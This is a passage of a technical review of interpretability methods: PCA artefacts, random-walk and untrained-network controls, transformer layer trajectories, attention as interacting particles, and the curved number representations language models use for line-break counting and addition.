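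Economists face the same problem, because many economic series drift over time. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, proved that a few components account for nearly all the variation in a large set of drifting series that have no common cause. The standard criteria for choosing the number of factors also tend to support these spurious factors, so we cannot rely on them to detect the error.

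### Smooth signals and signals that start late

Neural activity does not usually wander like a random walk, but its smoothness is enough to produce a circle when its principal components are plotted. Suppose the correlation between activity at two moments depends only on the time between them. The table of correlations then stays the same when shifted in time. Shifting a sine or cosine wave only mixes the sine and cosine of the same frequency, so these waves are nearly the table's principal components. In smooth data, the slow waves have the most variance and come first. A sine and a cosine of the same frequency have nearly equal variance, so plotting them against each other gives a circle.

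Small differences in timing can have a similar effect. Let f(t) be a single bump of activity that arrives late by a small amount δ, which varies from trial to trial. Then

f(t − δ) ≈ f(t) − δf′(t)

After we subtract the average, most of what remains is a multiple of f′, the slope of the bump. The slope is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so the first component looks like one cycle of a wave even though nothing in the data oscillates.

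Shinn (2023) named these artefacts in *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*. In a commentary on that paper, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that very different data sets, such as a round cloud of points, several overlapping clusters and the outline of a dinosaur, can produce identical components. They warn that more flexible methods have their own versions of the problem, and say that jPCA, for example, finds rotations where none exist. That example no longer holds up, since the leading critic of the motor cortex rotations later helped to show that jPCA does not create them. The general point still holds, because many different mechanisms are compatible with the result of any such method.

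### Real processes that resemble random ones

A process may not be random even if its principal components look like those of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used PCA to follow the weights of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network with about 25 million parameters, during training. The variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift, and many of the plots looked almost identical to those of a pure random walk. Yet the network was learning, which PCA did not reveal, and it finished with an accuracy of 71 per cent on images it had not trained on.

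It can hide an attractor in the same way. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed a walk with a pull towards the origin:

xₜ = (1 − α)xₜ₋₁ + noise

Without noise, the origin is an attractor whenever α is between 0 and 2. With noise in very many dimensions, the state moves away from the origin like a free random walk for about 1/(α(2 − α)) steps. It then wanders around a sphere whose radius is the square root of that number times the typical length of a noise step, and it practically never returns to the origin. If α is 0.01, the first phase lasts about 50 steps and the radius is about 7 times the typical noise step. A recording of 30 steps would look like free wandering, and a longer one would not show the state returning to the attractor. If the pull is weaker in some directions, those directions come to dominate the plot.

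Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, used PCA with these cautions in mind. They trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples, varying the number of rules in the training data. This problem has two ideal solutions with known formulas, one that generalises to new rules and one that specialises in the training rules. They represented each model by its predictions, ran PCA on all the training runs together, and then added the two ideal solutions to the plot. With an intermediate number of rules, the models' paths bent towards the general solution before ending near the specialised one.

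The first two components held only 27.5 per cent of the variance, and a random walk also produces a bend in this kind of plot. The conclusion is still credible because it does not depend on the bend. The models' errors on new rules fell and then rose, as expected if a general solution emerged and then disappeared. Distances measured directly between the models' predictions and the ideal ones, without PCA, supported the same conclusion.

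### Random walks as a control for language models

The same pictures have misled people who study language models. *The purposeful drunkard*, a forum post, describes finding one pattern that developed steadily through a model's layers and another that peaked in the middle layers and returned to its starting level. Running PCA on a random walk later showed that its first two components have these same shapes.

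Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) included the comparison in *Progressive Cramming*. They kept a language model's weights fixed and adjusted a single input vector until the model reproduced the first token of a text. They then added tokens one at a time, readjusting the vector after each, until they could no longer get a perfect copy within a fixed number of attempts. The successive vectors form a trajectory. In the main experiments, 30 to 100 principal components accounted for 99 per cent of the trajectory's variance, in spaces of 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions.

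A long walk of equal random steps needs only about 60 components to reach 99 per cent, so that result is not strong evidence of hidden simplicity on its own. Tarasov and colleagues therefore made a random walk from each trajectory, keeping the lengths of its steps but shuffling their order and giving each step a random direction.

| Model | Components in the real trajectory | Components in the random walk | Ratio |
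|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters | 13.1 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 15.3 | 18.3 | 0.84 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 33.2 | 40.6 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 82.8 | 51.3 | 1.61 |

In the three smaller models, the trajectories spread over only slightly fewer dimensions than random walks, so random walks would show most of the same apparent simplicity. In the largest model, the trajectory spread over more dimensions than its random counterpart. Without this comparison, the measurements would have suggested that the trajectories were low-dimensional in all four models.

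Tarasov and colleagues interpret the reversal as a sign of organised movement, in which the vector stays in one region for a while and then jumps to another. A second control gives this some support. When they shuffled the actual steps of the large model's trajectories, keeping their directions, long steps no longer tended to follow long steps. But a pull towards a centre can also give a trajectory more dimensions than a random walk, because it spreads the variance more evenly across components, as in the walk with a pull.

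The role of model size is also uncertain. The largest model belongs to a different family from the other three, and its trajectories averaged 1,438 steps, compared with 335 for the next largest. The number of components also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the vector. Raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1.0 increased the number of components for the 1.7-billion-parameter model from 33 to 100.

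Even where the low dimension count is real, two further checks limit what it could mean. Runs that started from the same vector but used different learning rates reached equally good solutions that were about 1.5 times as far from one another as from the starting point. The few dimensions therefore describe the path of one search, not the set of vectors that work. For Llama, about 83 components held 99 per cent of the variance, but reproducing the text almost perfectly took substantially more of them, so some of the information the model used was in the last 1 per cent.

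### Networks that have learned nothing

A random walk keeps almost nothing of a model except the sizes of its steps. A less drastic control keeps the model's design and input text but replaces its trained weights with random ones. Any result that still appears must come from the design, the text or the method of analysis, because the network has learned nothing.

In 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this control to sparse autoencoders, one of the most common tools for interpreting language models. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the passages that activate a direction and try to describe what they share, often using another language model to write and score the descriptions. Heap and colleagues found that transformers with random weights scored similarly to trained ones.

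Even a random network gives different words different vectors, so the autoencoder can find a direction that responds to one word or a group of words that often occur together. A description of that direction will be accurate but reveal nothing about what the model learned in training. We therefore cannot use a high score to distinguish learned computation from structure that was already in the text, although the directions in trained models can still be meaningful.

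In the recurrent networks from earlier cases, this control counted against comparing networks by the geometry of their activity, because the comparison did not reliably separate trained networks from untrained ones. But it supported the finding of low-dimensional activity in the networks that judged reviews, because that pattern appeared only after training.

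## Treating a transformer's layers as time

Fernando and Guitchounts applied the neuroscientists' methods to Llama 3.1 8B, with depth in place of time. They ran 1,000 short Wikipedia passages through the model and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each, before attention and before the feed-forward network in every layer. Each passage gave a trajectory of 64 states, with 4,096 numbers in each state. They call these numbers units, by analogy with recorded neurons. Random walks are also a useful control for their analysis.

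"Transformer Dynamics" reports that single units change smoothly from layer to layer and trace "unstable periodic orbits", and that the model's state moves back towards its original path after a disturbance. Much of this would also happen in a system that only added random vectors together.

### What addition alone produces

Across the passages, the values of most units at one sublayer correlated strongly with their values at the next. The correlations started above 0.8 and rose with depth. A layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the old value stays in the sum whichever axes we choose. Fernando and Guitchounts found this continuity unexpected because the stream has no privileged basis, but that would matter only if layers rotated the whole state.

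A short calculation shows how much similarity to expect. The cosine between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose a layer adds a random update at right angles to the state and 0.3 times as long. The cosine between the old state and the new one is then

1 / √(1 + 0.3²) ≈ 0.96

The same arithmetic applies to a single unit. If its update is independent of its value and has 0.3 times the standard deviation across passages, the correlation between successive values is also 0.96.

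Adding updates also makes the state grow. In this example, each update makes the state about 1.044 times as long, so 63 updates make it about 15 times as long. The updates grow by the same factor, which would look like acceleration. The last state has a cosine of about 0.07 with the first, so little of the original direction is left at the end, even though neighbouring states can be nearly identical.

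If the updates instead keep a constant length, the similarity between successive states rises with depth. After n such updates at right angles to one another, the cosine between the current state and the next is √(n/(n + 1)), which is 0.95 for n = 10 and 0.99 for n = 60. We should therefore expect high and rising similarity, together with growing activations, from a residual stream even if its updates are random.

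Some of the measurements are informative about Llama in particular, because adding updates to the state doesn't require the patterns they found. Attention changed the state less than the feed-forward network did. The updates stayed at a fairly constant length in the early layers and grew fastest in the last third of the model.

Fernando and Guitchounts also report that mutual information between successive values fell sharply in the early layers while correlation rose. Mutual information measures any statistical relationship, linear or not. For normally distributed values with correlation r, it equals −½ ln(1 − r²), so it should rise from 0.51 to 1.16 as r rises from 0.8 to 0.95. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model replaces complex nonlinear relationships with simpler linear ones. The formula in their paper could also explain the drop, because it sums probability densities without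 multiplying each by the area it covers. Densities fall as values spread out, so growing activations alone could lower the estimate.

Their plots of the whole trajectory have a similar problem. They reduced the states to two dimensions with PCA and with an autoencoder, a network trained to compress each state and rebuild it. Both methods gave smooth, curved paths, and later layers seemed to need fewer dimensions. But PCA also produces such curves from random walks. And both methods minimise squared error over all layers together, so they fit the long vectors of the late layers best, which can make those layers look simpler.

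### Rotations that random updates also make

Fernando and Guitchounts plotted each unit's value against its slope, or how fast the value changed from one sublayer to the next. The curves turned an average of 10.74 times over the 64 sublayers. When they shuffled the layers, the average was about zero. They compared the curves to unstable periodic orbits, which are closed loops that a state follows forever if it lies exactly on them but leaves after the smallest disturbance.

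The path in a plot of this kind has to turn clockwise. The point moves right in the upper half, where the slope is positive and the value is rising, and left in the lower half, where the slope is negative. So its direction of travel makes half a turn whenever the value switches between rising and falling, whatever causes the switch.

If a unit receives independent, normally distributed random updates, their sign should change at about half of the 62 places where one update follows another. That makes about 31 switches, or 15.5 turns. But the sublayers are coarse steps, and if we take the slope at each point as the average of the updates before and after it, about 15 per cent of the switches count as turns in the wrong direction. Each of these cancels a correct one, which leaves about 11 turns, close to the 10.74 in Llama.

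The shuffled control doesn't reveal this. Shuffled values would still turn clockwise if the slopes were recalculated from the new order. An average near zero suggests that each value kept its old slope, which breaks the link between value and slope that causes the turning. A random walk would have been a better control. Periodicity is also hard to define when the rule changes at every layer. The conference abstract by Fernando and Guitchounts leaves out the claim about periodic orbits.

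### Moving the state to see if it returns

The perturbation experiment is closer to the tests that worked in flies and mice. Fernando and Guitchounts gave the model the sentence "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that." and replaced its internal state at one of several layers. The new states formed a grid, typically ten by ten, in the plane of the first two principal components. They then plotted how the state moved over the next 12 sublayers.

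Their accounts of the outcome disagree. In the paper's results section, recovery is best after changes at layers 7, 15 and 23, and paths vary widely after a change at layer 0. According to the discussion, self-correction is most robust in the lower layers. In the conference abstract, where they call the result preliminary, the state moves back towards its original position after changes at layers 0 and 7 but not after later ones. We therefore can't say which layers, if any, reliably restore the state. A change at layer 31, the last in the model, can't test recovery because almost no layers remain.

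The researchers turned each point in the plane into a full replacement state by filling in the other 4,094 dimensions with their average over all passages and layers. This erased nearly everything specific to the sentence and the layer. The replacement states may also have been far from any the model normally produces, and an attractor only has to pull back nearby states. The researchers acknowledge that the method may not show how the model responds to subtler changes.

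Because each layer has different weights, a perturbed state can "return" only in the sense that its path gets closer to the normal path over some range of layers. Growing activations can make the two paths look closer than they are. Suppose the normal state has length 10 and we push it by 5 at a right angle, which gives a cosine of 0.89 between the two states. If later layers add the same large updates to both, the normal state might reach length 50 while the gap stays at 5. The cosine would then be 0.995, so the state would seem to have almost recovered even though no layer had reduced the gap.

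Attention could also cause the state to return. If the researchers replaced only the last token's vector, attention would keep bringing in information from the unchanged earlier tokens. This could move the state back even if it had no attractor of its own, just as a system that copies an outside signal returns to that signal after a disturbance. A better test would apply small pushes in many directions and measure both the distance and the angle at every later layer. Repeating the test in a network with random weights would show how much of any recovery comes from training.

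### Keeping the step lengths and randomising the directions

In *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025) used the kind of control that the rotation result needed. They compare attention to gravity, which bends paths by curving space, and predict that a word's path through the layers will bend too. They tested this on BERT and related models, which read a whole text at once instead of generating it token by token.

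They took one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences and measured the angle between consecutive updates. They also divided the length of each path by the straight-line distance between its ends. For every real path, they made 1,000 artificial ones with the same step lengths but random directions.

| Model | Angles below 80° or above 100° | Path length divided by direct distance | The same ratio for random directions |
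|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 45 of 1,100 | 5.29 | 3.42 |
| BERT large | 633 of 2,300 | 10.07 | 4.72 |
| RoBERTa large | 586 of 2,300 | 5.05 | 4.62 |
| DeBERTa base | 257 of 1,100 | 2.71 | 2.63 |

The angles in the random paths were almost always between 80° and 100°, because in the 768 dimensions of BERT base the angle between two random directions has a mean of 90° and a standard deviation of only about 2°. A few angles outside that range are therefore enough to rule out random directions, but 96 per cent of the angles in BERT base were still inside it.

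The ratio of path length to the distance between start and end is easier to interpret. A path of n unit steps at right angles to one another has length n and ends √n from its start, so its ratio is √n, or about 3.5 for the 12 layers of BERT base. The measured 5.29 means that some updates partly cancel earlier ones. Di Sipio and colleagues say that all their models exceeded the random ratio, but the small version of DeBERTa had a slightly lower ratio than its random paths in the test on separate sentences.

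These results are good evidence that successive updates are not independent random vectors, but not that the space is curved, because a path can bend in flat space, as a thrown ball's does. The control draws directions evenly from the whole space, whereas a trained layer may push most words in similar directions. A stricter control would replace each update with the same layer's update for a different word. This would keep what all words share and test whether anything about the path is specific to the word.

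Another experiment measured the effect of removing a word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one, such as "river" before "bank". In BERT base, this moved the path of the ambiguous word by 10.2 units on average, compared with 4.5 for removing a word such as "yesterday" from the end of the sentence. The comparison shows that context changes the path, which is what attention is for. But part of the difference may come from position rather than meaning, because only removing "river" changes the position of "bank" in the sentence.

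### Predicting right and wrong answers from the path

If the path through the layers reflects how a model reasons, it should differ between sound and unsound reasoning. Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026), in *Truth as a Trajectory*, tested this by giving models a question followed by a right or wrong answer and recording the state at every token and layer. They first tried fixed measures of motion, including speed, acceleration, curvature and total path length. Speed did best on Llama 3.1 8B, but no measure consistently matched the model's accuracy when it chose the answer it gave the highest probability. The measures did even worse on Qwen2.5-14B. No single rule, such as faster motion for correct answers, worked across models and datasets.

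They then trained a small recurrent network, an LSTM, on the full sequence of updates and compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the state at one middle layer as input. When both were trained on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and tested on eight other datasets, the LSTM averaged 79.3 per cent and the probe 70.5. After training on CommonsenseQA, which asks about everyday situations, the gap was much smaller, with the LSTM at 69.6 and the probe at 68.8.

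Two of their controls help show what the LSTM was using. A classifier that received the same updates without their order averaged 73.2 per cent after training on ARC-Challenge, so the order carries information. Given the states instead of the updates, the LSTM did better after training on ARC-Challenge, at 83.6 per cent, but worse after training on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, at 69.9 per cent against 76.8 with the updates. The updates are therefore not always a better signal than the states. The two are also not fully separate, because the updates sum to the final state minus the token's embedding.

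*Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* concludes that motion alone "under-determines the computation". For example, if negative values on a line mean "wrong" and positive values mean "right", an update of +2 moves a state at −3 to −1, which is still wrong, but moves a state at −1 to +1, which is right. For the same reason, a flow field in dynamical systems needs each arrow's position as well as its direction.

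The study adds two limited descriptions of position to the motion classifier. One records which of 128 regions the state falls in, and the other records the state's direction at six layers. The table gives average accuracy on eight reasoning datasets, counting a question as correct only if the right answer scored higher than every wrong one. The probe uses whichever layer did best in validation.

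| Model | Single-layer probe | Motion only | Motion and position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.7% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68.8% | 68.6% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.1% | 71.6% | 82.2% |

The motion classifier does slightly better than a better-chosen probe on one model, no better on the second and worse on the third. We can't compare these figures directly with the earlier ones, because the two studies get different results for a motion classifier trained and tested on ARC-Challenge with Llama. Damirchi and colleagues report 82.2 per cent, and the later study reports 62.2 per cent.

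The later study also checked for simpler explanations. It left out two popular datasets because picking the shortest answer scored 88.8 and 95.9 per cent on them. A motion classifier four times as wide did not close the gap, and little of an answer's wording could be recovered from what the classifier had learned. The model's own probabilities, another baseline, averaged only 55.1 per cent on the reasoning datasets, far below the full classifier, but beat it by 5 to 14 percentage points on three datasets of factual errors.

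These classifiers predict which answer is correct, but they do not show how the model works it out. Damirchi and colleagues acknowledge that the features their LSTM learns remain implicit. Neither study tested whether changing the features changes the model's answer. That test matters because, in the prefrontal network, a signal that was easy to read had little effect on behaviour. The models were also reading answers that someone else had supplied, so a difference between right and wrong answers may show only that the model recognises a correct answer, not that it follows the reasoning behind it. Damirchi and colleagues leave reasoning that models generate themselves to future work.

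### Tokens as interacting particles

Mathematicians have taken a different approach, replacing the trained model with an idealised one that they can analyse. They treat each token as a particle on a sphere or ellipsoid and let depth run continuously:

dxᵢ/dt = P(Σ αᵢⱼ V xⱼ)

The sum runs over all tokens j. The attention weight αᵢⱼ determines how strongly token j affects token i, the matrix V determines what token j passes on, and P removes any part of the motion that would take token i off the surface. The state consists of the positions of all the tokens, so this model avoids the problem of tracking only the last token.

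The simplest case has two tokens on a circle, with equal attention weights and V equal to the identity matrix. If φ is the angle between them, then

dφ/dt = −sin φ

Two tokens that start 90° apart are less than 6° apart after three units of time, and only tokens that start exactly opposite each other never meet. For larger groups, Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, derives a version of a general theorem from work by Geshkovski, Letrouit, Polyanskiy and Rigollet. The theorem assumes that the matrix for scoring pairs of tokens is symmetric, that it matches V in a precise sense, and that neither matrix changes with time. Under these assumptions, a quantity like height on a hill always increases until the tokens stop moving, so cycles are impossible, and every path ends at a fixed point. Results like this help explain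 why tokens in such models gather into clusters, and why some clusters last a long time before they merge.

Training does not enforce this symmetry. Mireles James dropped it and studied three tokens on an ellipse. If V has complex eigenvalues in suitable coordinates, the tokens can circle together forever, and the paper proves when this motion attracts nearby states and when it repels them. For one repelling case, simulations with more sharply focused attention gave strong evidence of chaos. The largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby states separate, was about 0.11, so a small difference doubled roughly every six units of time.

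Mireles James then joined 20 such groups into a system of 60 tokens. At least 26 independent directions of separation had exponents above 0.01, compared with 20 when the same groups were unconnected. These results are numerical evidence rather than proof, and depend on how the groups are connected. With two groups and a coupling strength of 0.1, one connection design remained chaotic while another appeared to settle into a repeating cycle.

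A trained language model breaks most of the assumptions behind both results:

- The theory keeps the same matrices at all times, but each layer of a trained model has its own.
- Its basic equation has one attention head and no feed-forward network, whereas real layers have many heads and a feed-forward network.
- Every token in the basic equation can attend to every other, but in a model like Llama a token can't attend to later ones.
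- The particles stay on a fixed surface. In Llama the residual stream grows with depth, because the model normalises a copy of the vector for each layer to use and leaves the stream itself unnormalised.

The clustering theorem therefore does not show that tokens in Llama converge, nor do the simulations show that Llama is chaotic. Both also describe long-run behaviour, whereas a language model stops after a few dozen layers. Mireles James ran the larger simulations for thousands of units of time and discarded at least the first 1,500. If one layer corresponded to one unit of time, an exponent of 0.11 would enlarge a small difference about 34 times over 32 layers, but the theory does not determine how much time a layer represents. Researchers could measure the growth directly by making a tiny change at one layer of a trained model and tracking it through the later layers.

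## Curved number representations that language models compute with

Some researchers have traced language models' calculations from one component to the next in tasks small enough to allow it, such as counting the characters in a line or adding two numbers. In the best-known cases, the model stores a number as a position on a curve in a few dimensions of the residual stream, and later components rotate or combine these positions.

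### Counting the characters in a line

Many texts that language models learn from, such as old emails and source code, have lines of limited width. To predict where such a line breaks, a model has to count the characters since the last newline, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. Its input is a list of tokens of varying length and includes none of these quantities. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. Given ordinary prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line.

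The researchers averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with the same character count, which gave 150 vectors. Six principal components explained 95 per cent of their variance. When joined in order of character count, the vectors formed a twisting curve that looked like a helix in the first three components.

The counts lie on a curve, even though a linear probe also read them accurately, with an R² of 0.985. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinct despite noise, and the model's normalisation steps remove most differences in length between vectors. A curve through several dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while all the vectors stay about equally long.

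The helix by itself is weak evidence that the language model computes with a curve, because PCA tends to find sine and cosine waves in any smooth data. Gurnee and colleagues show with a simple model that ripples appear whenever many such vectors have to fit into a few dimensions. Stronger evidence therefore has to come from how the language model builds and uses the curve.

Five attention heads in the first layer build most of the curved representation of a line's character count. Each attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output roughly estimates the count as the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, with a correction for long or short tokens. Each head's output lies almost along a straight line, and only their sum curves. These five heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, compared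 with 0.97 for eleven heads across the first two layers.

### Comparing the count with the line width

To score an earlier token, an attention head multiplies the current token's vector by one matrix and the earlier token's vector by another, then takes their dot product. A newline token's vector represents the width of the line it ends, on a curve like the one for character count. In some heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, the matrices rotate one curve relative to the other, so the head attends strongly to the newline when the character count is slightly less than the line width.

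A circle is enough to show how this works. Put count i at the angle ωi and width k at the angle ωk. If the head turns the count forward by ωε, the dot product is

cos(ω(k − i − ε))

The score is greatest when k − i = ε, so one fixed rotation can detect when ε characters remain, whatever the line width. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the score would be proportional to k times i, which does not peak at any particular difference between them.

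The formula also shows that one head can't distinguish all the values, because a cosine is symmetrical about its peak. A head tuned to 11 remaining characters gives the same score for 5 as for 17. Gurnee and colleagues report that one of Haiku's boundary heads has similar outputs for these two values. Haiku has sets of about three such heads. The heads in a set have different offsets, and their combined output separates all the values.

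A single circle is also imprecise. With a period of 150 characters, missing the peak by 5 characters lowers the score only from 1 to 0.98. The same miss would lower a component with a period of 30 to 0.5, which illustrates how the extra dimensions can add precision.

In its late layers, the model represents the number of characters left on the line and the length of the likely next word in almost perpendicular directions. Adding the two vectors makes it possible to separate the words that fit on the line from those that don't with a flat boundary. On real text, this boundary separated line breaks from other tokens with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

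### Changing the count inside the model

Gurnee and colleagues tested the curve by intervening on it. When they erased its six dimensions at one early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. They then took text wrapped at 50 characters, in which a sentence had reached 42 characters and the next word was "aluminum." At the last two tokens, they subtracted the average vector for the true character count and added the average vector for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line, even when they changed only the six dimensions.

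They also disrupted the count by changing only the input text. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code. Inserting it into the ordinary sentence drew these heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect, and strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to have a larger one. This is valuable evidence because the altered text is a normal input and doesn't force the model into an artificial state.

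The account is incomplete because Gurnee and colleagues did not study how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines or how it allows for uncertainty in its count.

### Replications and other countdowns

Haiku's weights are private, so replication required other models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families on text wrapped at 150 characters. The largest GPT-2 model predicted 19.7 per cent of the newlines, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8 per cent, so training data probably matters more than size. In Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe for the count was most accurate at layer 5, with an R² of 0.79, and three principal components explained 97 per cent of the variance among the average vectors.

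In the three strongest models that T-Tech measured, the curve made about one turn, with a fitted period of 154 to 155. But every line was wrapped at 150 characters, and PCA favours slow waves, so the shared period may come from the test text. Wrapping the text at another width would show whether it does.

T-Tech's results are correlational, but *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) added an intervention. Erasing the three main dimensions at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B greatly increased the model's line-breaking errors, while erasing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

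Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, found a similar arrangement in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model for sentences with a set length and final word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three heads in layer 18 read the target length from the prompt. One responded most strongly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end, so their total output rose as the sentence neared the target length.

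The same heads work when the model has to infer the length. After two random strings of equal length, the model predicts a third of the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activity at the closing marks of the first two strings with activity from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then predicted a shorter third string. The curves for target length and current position lined up in the same way as the curves for width and count do in Haiku. The heads were also active in other tasks in ordinary text, including formatting tables. The mechanism is more general than line breaking, although all these tasks amount to comparing a position with a goal.

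### Adding numbers by adding angles

Unlike counting up to a limit, which needs a comparison, addition has to produce a new number. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the vector for a number *a* as a weighted sum of nine terms: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for periods *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this a generalised helix because an ordinary helix is a line plus one circle.

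Each circle acts like a clock face. For 27 + 48, the angles are:

| Period | One unit turns | 27 | 48 | Total | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6° | 97.2° | 172.8° | 270° | 75 |
| 10 | 36° | 252° | 288° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 5 | 72° | 144° | 216° | 0° | Multiple of 5 |
| 2 | 180° | 180° | 0° | 180° | Odd |

The clock with period 100 could give the answer by itself if it were exact, but an error of 5 degrees on it shifts the answer by 1.4. The same error on the clock with period 10 shifts the answer by only 0.14. The slow clock therefore gives the approximate size, and the faster clocks determine the last digit.

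To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers ran it on a sum with a different first number, a′ + b. They replaced the vector at a′ with the helix's approximation of the vector for a, and measured how much the score for the answer a + b rose. The real vector for a raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer. The helix raised it by 7.21, or 86 per cent as much, while nine principal components raised it by 6.13 and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. The helix also worked for numbers left out of the fit. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, which suggests that the result isn't due to the formula being flexible enough to fit any data.

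The helix was a less complete description for other tasks. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix gave 5.16, the principal components 6.65, and the real vector 7.86. The principal components also did better than the helix for division and for solving x − a = 0, so the model's vectors for numbers contain structure that the helix leaves out.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token. The feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer. Adding the two vectors would not be enough to build it. On the clock with period 10, the vectors for 27 and 48 add up to one at 270°, although the right angle is 180°. The correct cosine needs products:

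cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

With A = 252° and B = 288°, this gives (−0.31)(0.31) − (−0.95)(−0.95), or −1, the cosine of 180°. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses identities like this but could not isolate the calculation.

When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was exactly 10 too low in 46 per cent of cases and exactly 10 too high in 28 per cent. These errors are consistent with the model getting the last digit right but the coarser estimate of the number wrong.

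*Convergent Evolution* (2026) gives reason not to assume that every model arrives at the same solution. In models trained only on addition, whether circles appeared depended on how the software split numbers into tokens. If a number took several tokens, the model had to work out each token of the answer as a remainder after dividing by 1,000, and circles formed. If a number was one token, whether circles formed depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights. Models with similar representations of numbers could also differ in functional structure.

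### A circle that Llama does not add with

Months and weekdays also lie on circles inside language models. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) showed in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converting 14 into February. It doesn't move halfway round the circle of months, though that would be a natural method.

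The researchers copied part of the internal state from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model typically answered February. Copying in the other direction made it answer 14. The two prompts must therefore share a representation of the sum before the model reduces it to a month. When Llama named the wrong month, copying its state into an addition prompt still gave the right sum in 63 per cent of cases. At the last token, information about the answer was present by layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

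Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of that layer's feed-forward network. Silencing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while silencing all the other neurons in that network cut it only to 86 per cent. The neurons form groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and each group's outputs add up to a vector whose direction gives the answer modulo the group's period.

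This supports the idea that Llama adds angles, for which Kantamneni and Tegmark had found weaker evidence in Llama than in GPT-J. It also gives a clue about the missing products. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two readings of its input. On the calendar and clock tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons took one number from each reading, but on ordinary sums every neuron mixed both numbers in both readings.

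### Rotating once instead of circulating

These rotations use the same mathematics as those in motor cortex, but they don't unfold over time. In the motor cortex equation dx/dt = Mx, M acts continuously on a state it has already changed. A boundary head applies its rotation once to obtain a score, and the rotated vector doesn't go through the same matrices again. The layers that build a sum have different weights, and each acts once per token. We therefore can't infer anything about memory or stability from the eigenvalues of such a rotation.

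Haiku's character count advances along its curve as a line gets longer, much as a fly's heading moves around a ring or a rat's position moves across the grid-cell torus. But the fly's circuit updates a stored heading, while Haiku recomputes the count at each token from the text since the last newline. A layer's output at one token can reach later tokens only in higher layers, except through the text the model generates, so the model has no loop that could hold the count in place. None of these studies shows that a state pushed off the curve returns to it.

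### Curves or separate features

Gurnee and colleagues started with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which described the model's activity with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these tracked the character count. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. Two or three neighbouring features are active at a time, so their strengths give a position between them. Together, the ten features reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks.

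Both descriptions fit, so we can't choose between them by how well they fit. The curve is simpler, because one rotation replaces a long list of interactions between features. But the researchers first tried to find the mechanism without features and made little progress, because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They also relied on features alone for the parts of the task that involve meaning, such as predicting the next word.

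The number of features may depend on the tool used to find them. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that an autoencoder can slightly reduce its error on a circle by covering it with ever more features, possibly at the expense of rarer features. In Haiku, dictionaries of different sizes divided the count in much the same way, which suggests that they did not keep adding features to it.

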